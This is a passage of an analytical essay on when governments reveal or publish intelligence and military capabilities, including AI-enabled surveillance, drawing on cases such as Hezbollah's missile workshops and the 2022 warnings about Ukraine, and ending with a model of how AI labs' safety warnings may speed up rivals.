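Green and Long mostly treat a countermeasure as a loss to the side that revealed its secret. Thomas Mahnken, who heads a defence research institute in Washington, points out that a government may want its rival to build one. He uses the term "selective disclosure" for revealing a capability to provoke a reaction, often an expensive one. For example, the Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor in response to fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. After the first stealth aircraft entered service, Moscow increased its air defence budget by 8 percent a year.

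Mahnken would have governments consider five things:

- how important the rival thinks the capability is
- how the rival's bureaucracy will react
- how fast the rival can counter it
- how much effort that will take
- how soon the revealing state can make its own next move

The last of these matters a great deal for software, because its owner may be able to update it faster than the rival can build new equipment.

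Selective disclosure can also include bluffs. In 1984, the Pentagon announced that an experimental interceptor had destroyed a missile warhead in flight. Three earlier tests had failed, and for the fourth the organisers illuminated the target so the interceptor's sensor could find it more easily. They had also planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that Moscow would believe the interceptor had worked. Soviet leaders took American missile defence seriously, but the Pentagon dropped the deception programme, partly because exposure would have damaged the American reputation for advanced technology. A government that bluffs in peacetime will also find it harder to convince its rival when it reveals a real capability during a crisis.

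Mahnken suggests that it might help the United States if its competitors worried about the safety of their nuclear forces, because they would then spend money on protecting them instead of on conventional weapons. Causing that worry would be especially risky in a crisis. A government has years in peacetime to dig shelters or build more launchers, but in a crisis it may have only days, and using its weapons before it loses them is quicker than building anything. Mahnken calls revealing capabilities in a crisis "problematic" and doubts that it would outweigh the political reasons for a conflict. He and Long prefer to reveal them in peacetime, whereas Jensen and colleagues built their model to find out when a crisis disclosure makes sense.

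### What the two tests leave out

Holmes objects that Green and Long use "capability" to mean equipment, such as a tank with a better gun, while the Pentagon defines it as the ability to complete a task. He thinks this distinction helps with the choice between revealing and concealing. A navy could reveal a capability by convincing its rivals that it can hit ships hundreds of miles away, while keeping the missile's technical details secret.

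Stealth supports Holmes's advice, but the advice works less well when a rival can work out what to fix just from knowing that the ability exists. A submarine commander who learns that he can be followed knows to make less noise or patrol elsewhere, even if he doesn't know how the enemy's equipment works.

Holmes also points out that secrecy can weaken a capability, because people fight badly with equipment they have never practised using. France developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, in such secrecy during the 1860s that its army had little chance to learn to use it, and Mahnken says the gun made almost no difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Similarly, commanders who have never trained with a secret piece of software may trust it too much or ignore it.

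Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) warn in *Clandestine Capabilities and Technological Diffusion Risks* that disclosure can also spread technology. A rival may copy what it sees as well as counter it. The Soviet Tu-160 bomber, for example, looks rather like the American B-1, a publicly announced programme that Mahnken says influenced its development. States with no part in the crisis can learn from a disclosure too.

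Green and Long reply in the correspondence. Their framework can accommodate the objection if a government treats the risk of copying as a third test. Long later described the tests as incomplete, which allows for adding one. Copying takes time, so it probably matters more to the long-term competition than to the outcome of a particular crisis. With AI, a rival may gain a lot just from learning that a method works, because it then knows which research is worth funding.

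### Which parts of AI-enabled sensing a rival can defeat

The sensors, data, model and access behind AI-enabled sensing do not all fail in the same way. Access, such as a flaw in a phone network, a spy or an ally's listening post, lets the owner collect information in places the rival tries to close off.

The timings below are rough estimates based on how these parts work. There is little public evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how well military AI copes with deception.

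| Part | What the rival can do | How soon this could work | Would retraining help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Hide launchers under cover, keep radios silent or move between satellite passes | Hours | Very little, if the sensor records nothing useful |
| Data | Change routes and routines | Days or weeks | Yes, after enough new observations |
| Model | Use decoys or change how launchers look | Days with decoys in stock, otherwise months | Yes, once analysts know which detections were false |
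| Access | Fix the flaw, change codes or arrest the spy | Hours to weeks | No |

Radio silence removes one of the clues that software combines, but it also cuts a launcher crew off from its commanders, which is a serious drawback for nuclear forces in a crisis. Moving the launcher makes an old picture useless, as the earlier example of the expanding search area showed, but it does less against a system that can follow the launcher continuously, and may even help that system if the launcher leaves a good hiding place.

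Decoys work by causing the model to mistake them for real targets. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 400 decoys, and its rival's software flags 90 percent of each as launchers. The software reports 90 real launchers and 360 false ones, so only one detection in five is correct. If people then label the decoys in new images and retrain the model, it might still flag 90 real launchers but only 10 percent of the decoys. False detections would fall to 40, and about 69 percent of all detections would be correct.

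Retraining the model may be quick, but analysts first have to find out which detections were false, and in a crisis they may have no safe way to check. If they mistakenly label decoys as real launchers, retraining makes the problem worse. Combining sources helps because a good decoy then has to match a real launcher's heat and radio signals as well as its shape.

Simple tactics can also defeat advanced technology. In 1999, Serbian air defences shot down an F-117 stealth aircraft with an old type of missile. Mahnken attributes this to low-technology methods, Serbian adaptation to American tactics, overconfident planning and luck.

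Satellites are among the safer things to reveal by Green and Long's tests, because rivals can already count them and the United States has so many that losing the use of one matters less. Access is usually the most important part to hide, because it may be irreplaceable and a rival can end it with a small repair. The model falls in between, since retraining can restore it if the sensors still work and the analysts have reliable new examples.

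A rival that sees only a finding, such as the position of one launcher, doesn't know which part of the capability produced it. It may change its codes, move its launchers and put out decoys all at once. A government that reveals a satellite finding can therefore lose intelligence sources that played no part in it.

Experts disagree about whether countermeasures would defeat surveillance in a longer contest. Charles Glaser and Steve Fetter argued that they could defeat American surveillance of mobile missiles. Green and Long (2017) replied that US efforts to find and destroy such weapons were far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter suggested. Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describes a related race between technologies that help states develop nuclear weapons and those that help others detect the work. AI could speed up both hiding and finding,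 but physical countermeasures may not keep pace. In one hypothetical from OpenAI, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster, while a navy still needs decades to replace its submarines.

### The closing window

Countermeasures create a danger in a crisis even when the disclosure works as intended. In the earlier bargaining example, A had a 0.7 chance of winning, and each side would lose 0.1 of the stake's value by fighting. Once B knew the truth, a split that gave A between 0.6 and 0.8 was better for both sides than an immediate war.

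Now suppose that B can use decoys and new routines to bring A's chance of winning down to 0.4. Once these work, B will give A at most 0.5 in a settlement, but A can expect 0.6 by fighting now. Before the disclosure, A could wait, because its secret would still be useful later. Revealing the secret corrected B's mistake, but it also gave A a reason to attack before its advantage disappears.

Fighting now is better for A if the countermeasures would reduce its chance of winning by more than the combined cost of war. If A's chance is p now and will be r later, and a and b are the costs of war to A and B, then fighting now is worth p − a to A, and the most that B will concede later is r + b. A therefore does better by fighting now if p − r > a + b. In the example, A's chance falls by 0.3 and the combined cost is 0.2, so the condition is met.

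Green and Long's tests therefore matter for avoiding war as well as for protecting secrets. If A had a substitute that kept its later chance at 0.6, B would still concede up to 0.7, and A would have no reason to hurry. A slow countermeasure also helps. Suppose B gives A 0.8 until the countermeasures work and 0.5 afterwards, and let w be the share of the stake's total value that comes from the earlier period. A prefers this to war if 0.8w + 0.5(1 − w) > 0.6, so w must exceed one third. Even if B handed over the whole stake for the earlier period, w would still have to exceed one fifth. A month of better terms probably wouldn't be enough for A, though a decade might be.

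B can also work out that A has a reason to attack soon, so it has grounds to raise its estimate of the chance of an attack. If B rushes to deploy its decoys, A has less time to use its advantage. If B moves its launchers out of their garrisons to protect them, A's software may flag the movement as preparation for war. B could promise not to make any repairs, but A would have trouble checking whether B had changed its codes or stored decoys in a warehouse. B may then decide that striking first is safer than waiting, even though it wanted a settlement.

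The argument is stronger in theory than in the historical record. In none of Green and Long's four cases did the United States start a war to use a capability before it faded. American officials in 1961 also expected the Soviet Union to deploy a new missile the following year, which would have reduced their advantage, and Kennedy still did not attack. Nuclear war would have done so much damage to both sides that even a large fall in the chance of winning could not justify it. Governments might expect a limited conventional war to be less destructive, so they are more likely to be tempted to start one before their advantage fades.

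The argument also depends on B being able to reopen the settlement after it has repaired its weaknesses. Long gave this possibility as his main reason for doubting the value of disclosure in a crisis. He told International Security that a rival could back down, fix whatever the disclosure had exposed and return to a territorial dispute two years later. The window matters much less if A can secure its gains before it closes. If B hands over an island and A fortifies it, B may be unable to get it back even after A's software stops working. But if B only agrees to withdraw its troops from the island's waters, it can send them back as soon as its decoys are ready.

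## Publishing what the rival is doing

A government that wants to influence a rival without revealing a capability can publish just a finding, such as the address of a weapons workshop or the number of troops near a border. Israel has done this for years against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group backed by Iran. The United States and Britain did it on a much larger scale before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

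### How publication puts pressure on a rival

Ofek Riemer and Daniel Sobelman, two Israeli scholars who served in military intelligence, use the term "coercive disclosure" for publishing intelligence about a rival to change what the rival does. In *Coercive Disclosure* (2019), they argue that a government can use intelligence as it uses military or economic power, to convince a rival that carrying on will be painful.

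The publication doesn't have to include an explicit threat. If a government with a record of bombing secret workshops shows that it knows where one is, the owners can infer that it might be bombed. Riemer and Sobelman call this an "informational threat". In April 2019, for example, the Israeli army published a picture of Bahaa Abu al-Atta, a Palestinian Islamic Jihad commander in Gaza, and blamed him for rocket fire. In *First an Inch, then a Mile*, Riemer (2020) interprets this as a warning that Abu al-Atta could be killed if the rocket fire continued. Israel killed him that November, so the threat was real, but it had evidently not changed his behaviour enough to satisfy Israel.

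Whether or not the rival believes the threat, publication also takes options away from it. Hezbollah can't go on using a secret site once its address is public, and an army whose plan has been printed in newspapers can't count on surprise. Riemer writes that disclosure "consumes" the exposed facilities. The rival also has to look for the leak, and the search can make the people who shared the secret distrust each other.

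Finally, a rival can easily ignore a private message, but a public one also reaches its citizens, its allies and international inspectors. *Coercive Disclosure* (Riemer and Sobelman, 2023) includes Turkey's campaign after the 2018 murder of the Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi as a case. Turkey's president announced that officials from Saudi Arabia, the United States, Germany, France and Britain had listened to recordings of the killing, which made it harder for those governments to claim ignorance.

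Riemer and Sobelman accept that coercive disclosure can fail against an opponent that is determined or cares little about public and international pressure. Riemer adds that a government that publishes a secret and then does nothing may look afraid to act. If a government publishes often, a rival whose new site goes unmentioned may conclude that nobody has found it. Riemer and Podeh (2026), in *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure*, studied Israel's campaign in the early 1960s against German scientists working on Egypt's missiles. They warn that such campaigns can achieve too little, have unintended effects or harm the government that started them.

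### Hezbollah's missile workshops

In 2017, Israel began a public campaign against workshops in Lebanon where, it said, Iran was helping Hezbollah turn inaccurate rockets into precision-guided missiles. Israel was reluctant to bomb the workshops. After it attacked an arms shipment on the Syrian-Lebanese border in February 2014, Hezbollah struck back at Israeli forces. According to *Not by the Media Alone*, Riemer's 2018 analysis for the Israeli research institute INSS, Israel had not attacked Lebanese territory since.

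The story first appeared in a Kuwaiti newspaper in March 2017, and the Israeli press hinted that Israel was behind the report. Three months later, the head of Israeli military intelligence confirmed it in a public lecture. Reports that Israel might attack the workshops caused a minor war scare, which peaked during an Israeli military exercise in September. That month, the Israeli chief of staff said Hezbollah had no precision weapons in Lebanon that threatened Israel's strategic assets, but the workshops were in the news again by early 2018.

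In September 2018, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu showed the UN General Assembly a map of three sites near Beirut's airport. The Israeli army released a video with more details, and people in Beirut received text messages about the sites.

Hezbollah cleared out all three sites within days, according to a senior Israeli intelligence official cited by Riemer and Sobelman. Having to find new sites disrupted its plans for a while, but it didn't give up the project. Lebanon's foreign minister, a political ally of Hezbollah, took foreign ambassadors on a tour meant to show that Israel was wrong. Other governments put little pressure on Lebanon, and even people living near the sites didn't publicly criticise Hezbollah.

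The disclosure therefore gave away Israel's knowledge of three buildings but achieved little else. Riemer concluded at the time that Israel's repeated use of the media had made it look unwilling to attack in Lebanon. Fearon's distinction between strength and resolve helps explain this. Netanyahu's map was good evidence that Israel could find the workshops, but Hezbollah already had several years of evidence that Israel would not bomb them. Riemer and Sobelman think disclosure is often not enough on its own and has more potential when a government combines it with credible threats and force.

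### The warnings about Ukraine

US intelligence detected a large Russian build-up near Ukraine in April 2021. Most of the troops soon went back to their bases, but some stayed, along with equipment that would make it easier for the others to return. The Intercept (2022) reported that Russia did little to hide these movements. Russia's intentions were harder to discover. From that summer, American and British intelligence saw a small group of senior Russians planning to invade the whole country, according to an official interviewed for the BBC's *Ukraine*.

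In early November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to warn the Kremlin privately that Washington knew about the plan and that Russia would face severe consequences if it invaded. The trip itself was public. Burns met the head of Russia's Security Council and spoke to President Putin, as the Kremlin confirmed in The Moscow Times' *Putin, CIA Chief Discuss ‘Regional Conflicts’* (2021). One official told the BBC that some Russian officials first heard from Burns that their country might be serious about attacking.

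Evans (2021) wrote a few days later, in *CIA director and Putin have a phone chat*, that the conversation had helped lower concern in Washington. Burns (2023) gave a different account in his lecture *A World Transformed and the Role of Intelligence*, saying he had found Putin and his advisers "unmoved by the clarity of our understanding" and convinced that their chance to dominate Ukraine was disappearing. He left more worried than when he arrived. But according to a speech reported by Myre (2022), he also thought Putin had not yet made an irreversible decision, so the warning may still have come in time.

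The bargaining model may explain why it had so little effect. Burns was telling Putin about Putin's own plan, so Putin learned only that Washington knew about it and how Washington intended to respond. Putin's worst mistake was underestimating how well Ukraine would fight, and Washington could not correct that because it had made a similar one. Western intelligence agencies saw that Russian leaders were too confident of a warm welcome, but they too expected Russia's army to win within weeks. Putin's belief that time was running out was also a commitment problem, which better information does not solve.

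The director of national intelligence, Avril Haines, briefed NATO about two weeks after Burns's trip. In early December, the Washington Post published details of a planned Russian offensive by 100 battalion tactical groups, with an estimated 175,000 troops. In January, Britain described a Russian plan to install a puppet government in Kyiv and named people who might serve in it. In February, American officials warned that Russia was planning a fake film of a Ukrainian attack. According to Brookings' *Preempting Putin*, the plan involved corpses, staged Ukrainian military equipment and actors playing mourners.

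Dylan and Maguire (2022), in *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War*, write that the disclosures became more frequent and detailed over these months. The early ones relied mainly on open sources and less sensitive images of troops, while the later ones probably drew on more sensitive sources. Dylan and Maguire suggest that American and British officials may have given up on deterring Russia and started trying to ensure that the world would blame it for the war.

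Officials showed the build-up in commercial satellite images, which protected their own satellites and let outsiders check the claim. But such images can't prove that somebody is planning a fake film. When the State Department described that plot, a reporter asked for the declassified evidence. The spokesman replied that he had just delivered it, and the reporter objected that he had only made allegations. The Japan Times (2022) reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also complained that the Americans were making the danger sound as acute as possible.

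### What the warnings achieved

In January 2022, the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told Parliament that declassifying intelligence was meant to help achieve "credible deterrence". NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that the alliance had exposed Russia's pretexts in the hope of reducing the risk of an invasion, according to Stars and Stripes (2022). The disclosures failed to deter Russia, which invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

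Huminski (2023), in *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence*, argues that deterrence was only a secondary goal of publishing the intelligence, and that perhaps nothing short of Ukraine's surrender would have satisfied Putin. He thinks the main goal was to persuade sceptical allies, and that this worked much better. In December, the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed to want a "new start" with Moscow. By mid-February, he was warning of serious consequences and dismissing Russian claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine. But Germany would not publicly threaten to cancel a major gas pipeline from Russia until Russia recognised the breakaway provinces shortly before the invasion.

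France was harder to persuade. The United States and Britain would not share their sources, and French intelligence thought Russia was bluffing until almost the eve of the invasion. The head of French military intelligence later lost his job over this mistake. American and British officials believe the disclosures made the Western response faster and more united. They are probably right, but the invasion itself gave the allies a strong reason to unite, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier warnings added.

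Huminski thinks it plausible that the disclosures also stopped Russia from staging some of the attacks it had planned to blame on Ukraine. But when an exposed plot doesn't happen, outsiders can't easily tell whether the exposure stopped it or the intelligence was wrong. Dylan and Maguire describe a similar problem in 1961, when Britain sent troops to Kuwait to prevent an Iraqi attack that never came. Exposing Russia's pretexts made the war in Ukraine harder to justify abroad, but Putin went ahead without a convincing one.

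Dylan and Maguire also ask whether public exposure made it harder for Putin to back down without losing face. It may have, but Russia was denying that it planned to invade, so Putin could have sent his troops home and ridiculed the Americans for panicking.

The Ukraine case is less useful for judging whether disclosures can frighten a rival into attacking. The United States and its allies threatened Russia with sanctions and promised to help Ukraine, but they did not threaten to attack Russian forces themselves. Putin therefore had little reason to see the published findings as a list of targets for an American strike.

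### What the targets learned about being watched

How much a disclosure reveals about its source depends partly on its form. Dylan and Maguire distinguish raw intelligence, such as recordings and images, from finished assessments and from official statements based on them. In 1927, the British prime minister quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify a police raid on the Soviet trade mission in London. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades Britain was much less able to read the most secret Soviet diplomatic messages.

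Before the invasion of Ukraine, Washington and London mostly avoided publishing raw intelligence, but Huminski argues that their disclosures were still detailed enough to show that the United States had high-level sources or had broken into Russian communications. American officials even told reporters about Russian officials' private doubts over the cost of an invasion. Burns's visit showed that he knew about a plan many Russian officials had not heard of, so Russian investigators could start with the small group of people who had.

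Huminski has no doubt that Russia has looked for the sources or will do so, but he gives no evidence of what it found or changed. American and British officials were still publishing new details in February, three months after Burns's visit, so Russia had evidently not shut off all their sources by then. Or Russia may have found some of them and been using them to spread false stories, a concern that Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division, raised just before the invasion. The invasion proved the main warning right, but it didn't confirm every alleged plot.

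There is better evidence that Russia changed its security practices after an earlier disclosure. Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, exposed Russia's role in the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine. Russia then tried to restrict front-line soldiers' access to mobile phones and social media.

Hezbollah learned in 2018 that Israel had penetrated its missile project, but it could tell little from Netanyahu's map about how. Israel could have found the three sites through a spy, an intercepted call or an aerial photograph. Hezbollah left the sites, but Riemer and Sobelman do not report whether it also changed its communications. If Israel had a spy in the project, the spy might have moved with Hezbollah to the new workshops.

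### When a finding gives away the capability

Publishing a finding can reveal the capability behind it. In 2010, the Israeli army released an aerial photograph of al-Khiam, a village in southern Lebanon, with Hezbollah's positions marked on it. One well-placed informant might have explained that. The following year, Israeli officials gave the Washington Post a map showing 950 Hezbollah installations, too many to attribute to luck. Gadi Eisenkot, the general then commanding Israel's northern front, later said the purpose of using intelligence publicly was "to terrify" the enemy. Some of his colleagues accused him of giving away hard-earned targets.

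A very recent finding can be just as revealing. If a government publishes a launcher's position ten minutes after it parked, the rival knows that the whole process, from collecting the data to approving the release, took less than ten minutes. The government's own armed forces could get the information even sooner because they wouldn't have to wait for it to be declassified. Blurring the picture hides the camera's quality but not how fast the process was. Waiting a week gives away much less, but by then the launcher has gone and the disclosure may no longer affect the crisis.

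A government can also reveal too much by letting the rival know how it uses its intelligence. In April and May 2022, American insiders told reporters that US intelligence had helped Ukraine kill Russian generals and sink the Moskva, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Biden reportedly called the leaks "reckless" and worried that they could lead to a war with Russia. Earlier disclosures had shown that the United States was watching Russian forces, but these leaks linked that surveillance to attacks on them.

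AI makes a single finding more likely to reveal a capability. Suppose 10,000 satellite images cover all the places where a rival might hide its launchers. An analyst who needs an hour to search each image would take about five working years to search them all. With searches that slow, a rival that sees one of its launchers in a published photograph can reasonably assume that someone had a tip about where to look. Software that takes one second per image could search all 10,000 in less than three hours. If the rival thinks software found the launcher, it has to consider that the same search may have covered every other hiding place.

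The search can also cover old data. In CIA's *Billington CyberSecurity Summit Fireside Chat* (2022), Burns said that rival intelligence services were using AI to look through years of data for patterns in his officers' activities. The same method could work on old images of launchers. Once software has learned what one type of hiding place looks like, its owner can look for others in images taken before the rival knew they could be recognised. Moving the exposed launcher to a similar shelter would not help much. Hezbollah would have had this problem in 2018 if Israel had found its workshops by recognising a pattern of deliveries or construction that the new sites shared.

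Even commercial images can reveal how the US government searches for things. They worked well in Ukraine partly because the Russian build-up was too big to hide and independent analysts could see it too, so publishing them revealed little about US search methods. If the government publishes a commercial photograph of one camouflaged launcher in a large forest, the rival may learn nothing about American satellites, but it will wonder how anyone knew which photograph to look at.

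The rival may also overestimate the software. Suppose there are 100 launchers, each in a different one of the 10,000 images. The software finds 60 of them and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,900 empty images, or 198, so fewer than one in four of its detections is correct. Analysts can check a few by hand and publish the best one. The rival sees that correct detection, but not the 40 missed launchers or the 198 false detections.

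In a crisis, the government might want to correct the rival's impression that the software finds every launcher, so that the rival doesn't fear for its whole force. But the most convincing way to do that would be to reveal which launchers the software missed, and that would show the rival where to hide the rest.

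## How a rival infers strength and intent from a disclosure

When a government publishes a photograph of a rival's hidden launcher, the rival will want to know whether the photograph is genuine, whether the government could take another one tomorrow, why it published this one now, and what it will do with what it sees. The first question is usually easy to answer, because the rival knows where its launcher was. The others are harder, especially when software found the launcher.

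### Signals and indices

In a 1970 book, the American political scientist Robert Jervis separated signals, which a state can easily send whether or not they are true, from indices. Snyder's *Robert Jervis* describes indices as evidence that is too costly, or too much a part of what the state is, to fake. Scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals", and Fearon's examples of mobilising troops and building weapons count as indices. An index doesn't have to be a message, though. Even if a government says nothing about its satellites, it still has to launch them, and amateurs can track them.

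A photograph of a launcher is an index that the government saw that particular launcher, since it could hardly have guessed the spot. The photograph is only a signal that the government can find launchers whenever it likes, because one lucky find would be enough to produce it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls this problem "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send the signal without doing the thing it is supposed to show.

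Rivals therefore look for evidence that nobody produced for them to see. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines what the Chinese military has asked AI suppliers to build. Most of the requests had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments and prototypes. A buyer that wants working equipment can't easily mislead its suppliers about what it needs. But Jervis also studied how states manipulate indices, and a military that knows foreigners read its tenders could start writing some of them for those readers.

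### Could they do it again?

Suppose B has 100 launchers and thinks A's software is equally likely to be a version that finds 10 of them on a typical day or one that finds 90. A then publishes the correct position of one launcher of its own choosing. Either version would have found at least one, so B has learned almost nothing and should still put the chance that A has the better version at 50 percent. If B had instead picked the launcher at random and challenged A to find it, a correct answer should have made B 90 percent sure that A has the better version, because that version is nine times as likely to succeed.

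A could show that its software is good by naming 40 launchers at once, since poor software couldn't find that many. But this would also show B that A could aim at all 40. Evidence of a repeatable capability becomes more frightening as it becomes more convincing.

A government can demonstrate most weapons without revealing everything about them. It can parade a missile or test it where foreign radars can follow the flight. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) explains that this is difficult with AI because even the engineers who build a model often can't trace how it reached an answer, and developers keep their models and training data to themselves. Governments also have reasons for secrecy.

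B might not learn much even from an honest test score. A model that has learned to recognise launchers in a desert may miss them in a snowy forest. Horowitz adds that some military algorithms, such as those that warn of a nuclear attack, would have to learn from simulated events because real ones are so rare. Tracking has a similar problem, because software learns a unit's habits in peacetime, and in a crisis the unit leaves its garrison and stops following those habits.

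The other side may also be trying to fool the software. A 2021 article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, described how an opponent could deliberately show or hide things according to how a model weighs them. A can't fully test its software against tricks that B hasn't used yet, so A may be wrong about its own strength. It could in good faith reveal a capability it doesn't have. B would find this harder to detect than a bluff, because A's officials would believe what they were saying and act accordingly, and might take risks based on it.

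Horowitz thinks new technologies often go through a period of hype, when people believe they work better than they do. A "trust gap" can follow, when the technology has improved but people still doubt it. The argument is about the technology's users, but foreign analysts hear about many of the same successes and failures. They may therefore make the same mistakes, though not necessarily at the same time as the owner.

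Published research has similar limits as evidence. In April 2026, Chinese researchers described an AI system that analyses satellite images, draws conclusions and acts on them. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) called this a first step towards transparency. But one of the researchers, Wang Lei of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said the team had not yet explored using it in larger, real settings. A foreign reader learns what the designers want the system to do, but can only guess whether the Chinese armed forces use anything like it.

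### Bluff or worst case

A rival that can't measure a capability may mistake it for a bluff or wrongly assume that it works perfectly. Western reactions to Chinese claims about AI that detects submarines show both tendencies. According to Army Recognition's *China claims artificial intelligence breakthrough threatening the stealth of US nuclear submarines*, a system that performed as described would make missile submarines much less likely to survive and would probably force nuclear powers to spend money on countermeasures. The German broadcaster DW reported that Western military experts doubted the system was an immediate threat.

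B may wrongly dismiss a real capability and keep bargaining on a mistaken estimate of its odds, or wrongly believe in a perfect one and perhaps conclude that its nuclear forces are exposed. Leaders tend to see what they expect to see, often because of a half-remembered historical lesson, and Snyder describes this as one influence on which mistake a government makes. Officials who have watched American weapons programmes fail, for example, will find it easy to dismiss a new one.

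A government's reaction also depends on how much it has to lose. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state which cannot be destroyed by a surprise attack can wait rather than react to the first ambiguous sign of danger. A more vulnerable state has less time to make sure. Suppose B rates the harm of dispersing its launchers at 5 and the harm of losing them at 100. If dispersal would save them, B should disperse them once it thinks the chance of losing them is above 5 percent. B can therefore have good reason to disperse them even if it thinks A's claim is probably false, so A can't count on B's scepticism to keep the crisis calm.

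Some Chinese evidence suggests this kind of caution. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* cites a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. These writings focused mainly on preventing systems from missing something real, whereas American military analysts had different priorities. An organisation that worries most about missing an attack will probably take a foreign surveillance claim seriously. But engineers wrote most of this kind of literature for other engineers, so it is weak evidence of how a leader would decide in a crisis.

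### What Chinese analysts make of American surveillance

Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* reports that Chinese experts disagree about how much American AI threatens their country's nuclear forces. One analyst wrote in 2019 that the growing American ability to detect, track and attack missiles threatened China's nuclear capabilities and weakened mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each country can devastate the other. A 2025 publication from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies describes American use of AI in nuclear command systems as another threat to China's second-strike force, the weapons China expects would survive an attack and be available for retaliation. It predicts that China will respond by making its forces more mobile and better at penetrating defences.

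The sceptics make practical objections. A 2020 article in *The Journal of International Studies* pointed out that drones with conventional explosives can do little damage to a reinforced missile silo and would struggle to find launchers in mountain caves or submarines in a large ocean. Horowitz similarly argues that covering even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take a very large number of sensors, and that better AI doesn't solve the problem of powering them.

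Chinese concern about submarines also fits Jervis's point about vulnerability. China has six missile submarines in service, compared with fourteen for the United States. A scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations wrote in December 2024 that researchers were studying what AI could do to such submarines because China's are fewer and perform worse than those of other nuclear powers. Other Chinese analysts see an opportunity in the same technology and suggest using cheap underwater drones to watch the passages that foreign missile submarines must use.

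These writings show what Chinese specialists argue about, but China's leaders may think differently. Most of them discuss American AI in general rather than a particular disclosure. The Chinese military's own progress is also uncertain. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, based on 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022, reports that it was difficult to establish how far either country's armed forces had got with AI, let alone compare them.

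A foreign government may also count a company's achievements as its home state's. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players of the board game Go. The writers consistently linked the abilities of DeepMind, which is owned by Google's parent company, to American state power. If that habit persists, a company could make Beijing more worried about American surveillance even when no one in Washington intends to send a message.

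In Russia, BFM.ru's account of Maven comes close to the worst-case reading, although a news report is weak evidence of what Russian commanders believe.

### Why show it now?

A rival can also learn something from a government's decision to speak at all, as a recent announcement by an AI company illustrates. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders repair the affected systems. In warning the public about the danger, Anthropic also told competitors that it had built a model able to find such flaws. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing".

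*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) bases a mathematical model on this announcement. Laboratory A has found proof of a dangerous capability. A knows whether its research is advanced, but its competitor, B, does not. Publishing a warning would prove that the danger is real without revealing how far A has got. But because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, the warning would also give B some evidence that A may be ahead.

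B then decides whether to speed up its own research, which Ding calls pursuit. Proof of danger makes rushing look riskier, but the hint that A is ahead makes catching up more valuable. The result depends on these quantities:

- **q** is the chance that a laboratory with proof of a danger is advanced, before B takes account of the laboratory's choice to speak. (It is unrelated to the q used earlier for the chance of an attack.)
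- **u** is how likely B must think it is that A is advanced before speeding up is worthwhile.
- **K_L** is what a less advanced laboratory loses if B speeds up, and **K_H** is what an advanced one loses. K_H is larger because an advanced laboratory has a lead to protect.
- **b** is what A gains by warning, including greater safety and any outside reward.
- **C** is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each laboratory's actual cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and C.

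Take q = 0.6, u = 0.5, K_L = 1, K_H = 2, C = 5 and b = 1.2. If B never reacted to warnings, advanced and less advanced laboratories would be equally willing to publish them. After a warning, B would then put the chance that A was advanced at 60 percent, above its 50 percent threshold, so it would want to react. If B always reacted, an advanced laboratory would gain 1.2 from a warning and lose 2, so it would not publish one. Every warning would then come from a less advanced laboratory, and B would have no reason to react.

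The stable outcome lies between these extremes. B speeds up after a share x of warnings, where

x = b / b†, with b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u).

The quantity b† is the gain from warning at which B would react every time. Here b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1)/0.1 = 4, so B speeds up after 1.2/4 = 30 percent of warnings.

Now suppose that a government starts rewarding laboratories for reporting dangers, which raises b to 2. Among 1,000 laboratories that have found proof of a danger, 600 of them advanced, the model gives these results:

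| | b = 1.2 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that warn | 72 of 600 | 120 of 600 |
| Other laboratories that warn | 72 of 400 | 120 of 400 |
| B's belief that a laboratory that warns is advanced | 50% | 50% |
| Share of warnings after which B speeds up | 30% | 50% |
| Number of warnings after which B speeds up | About 43 | 120 |

B's belief doesn't change because two effects cancel out. The reward persuades more advanced laboratories to speak, which would make B more suspicious of each warning. B therefore speeds up more often, which discourages some of those laboratories from speaking. Someone monitoring only B's opinion of the laboratories would miss that B was speeding up almost three times as often. Ding notes that the belief stays exactly the same only if all competitors have the same threshold, and rises somewhat if their thresholds differ.

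The Mythos announcement isn't a clean test of the model because Anthropic published performance scores along with the warning, so competitors could judge its progress directly. OpenAI soon expanded its programme giving trusted users access to cybersecurity tools, but that programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic influenced the expansion. There is clearer evidence that AI companies react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

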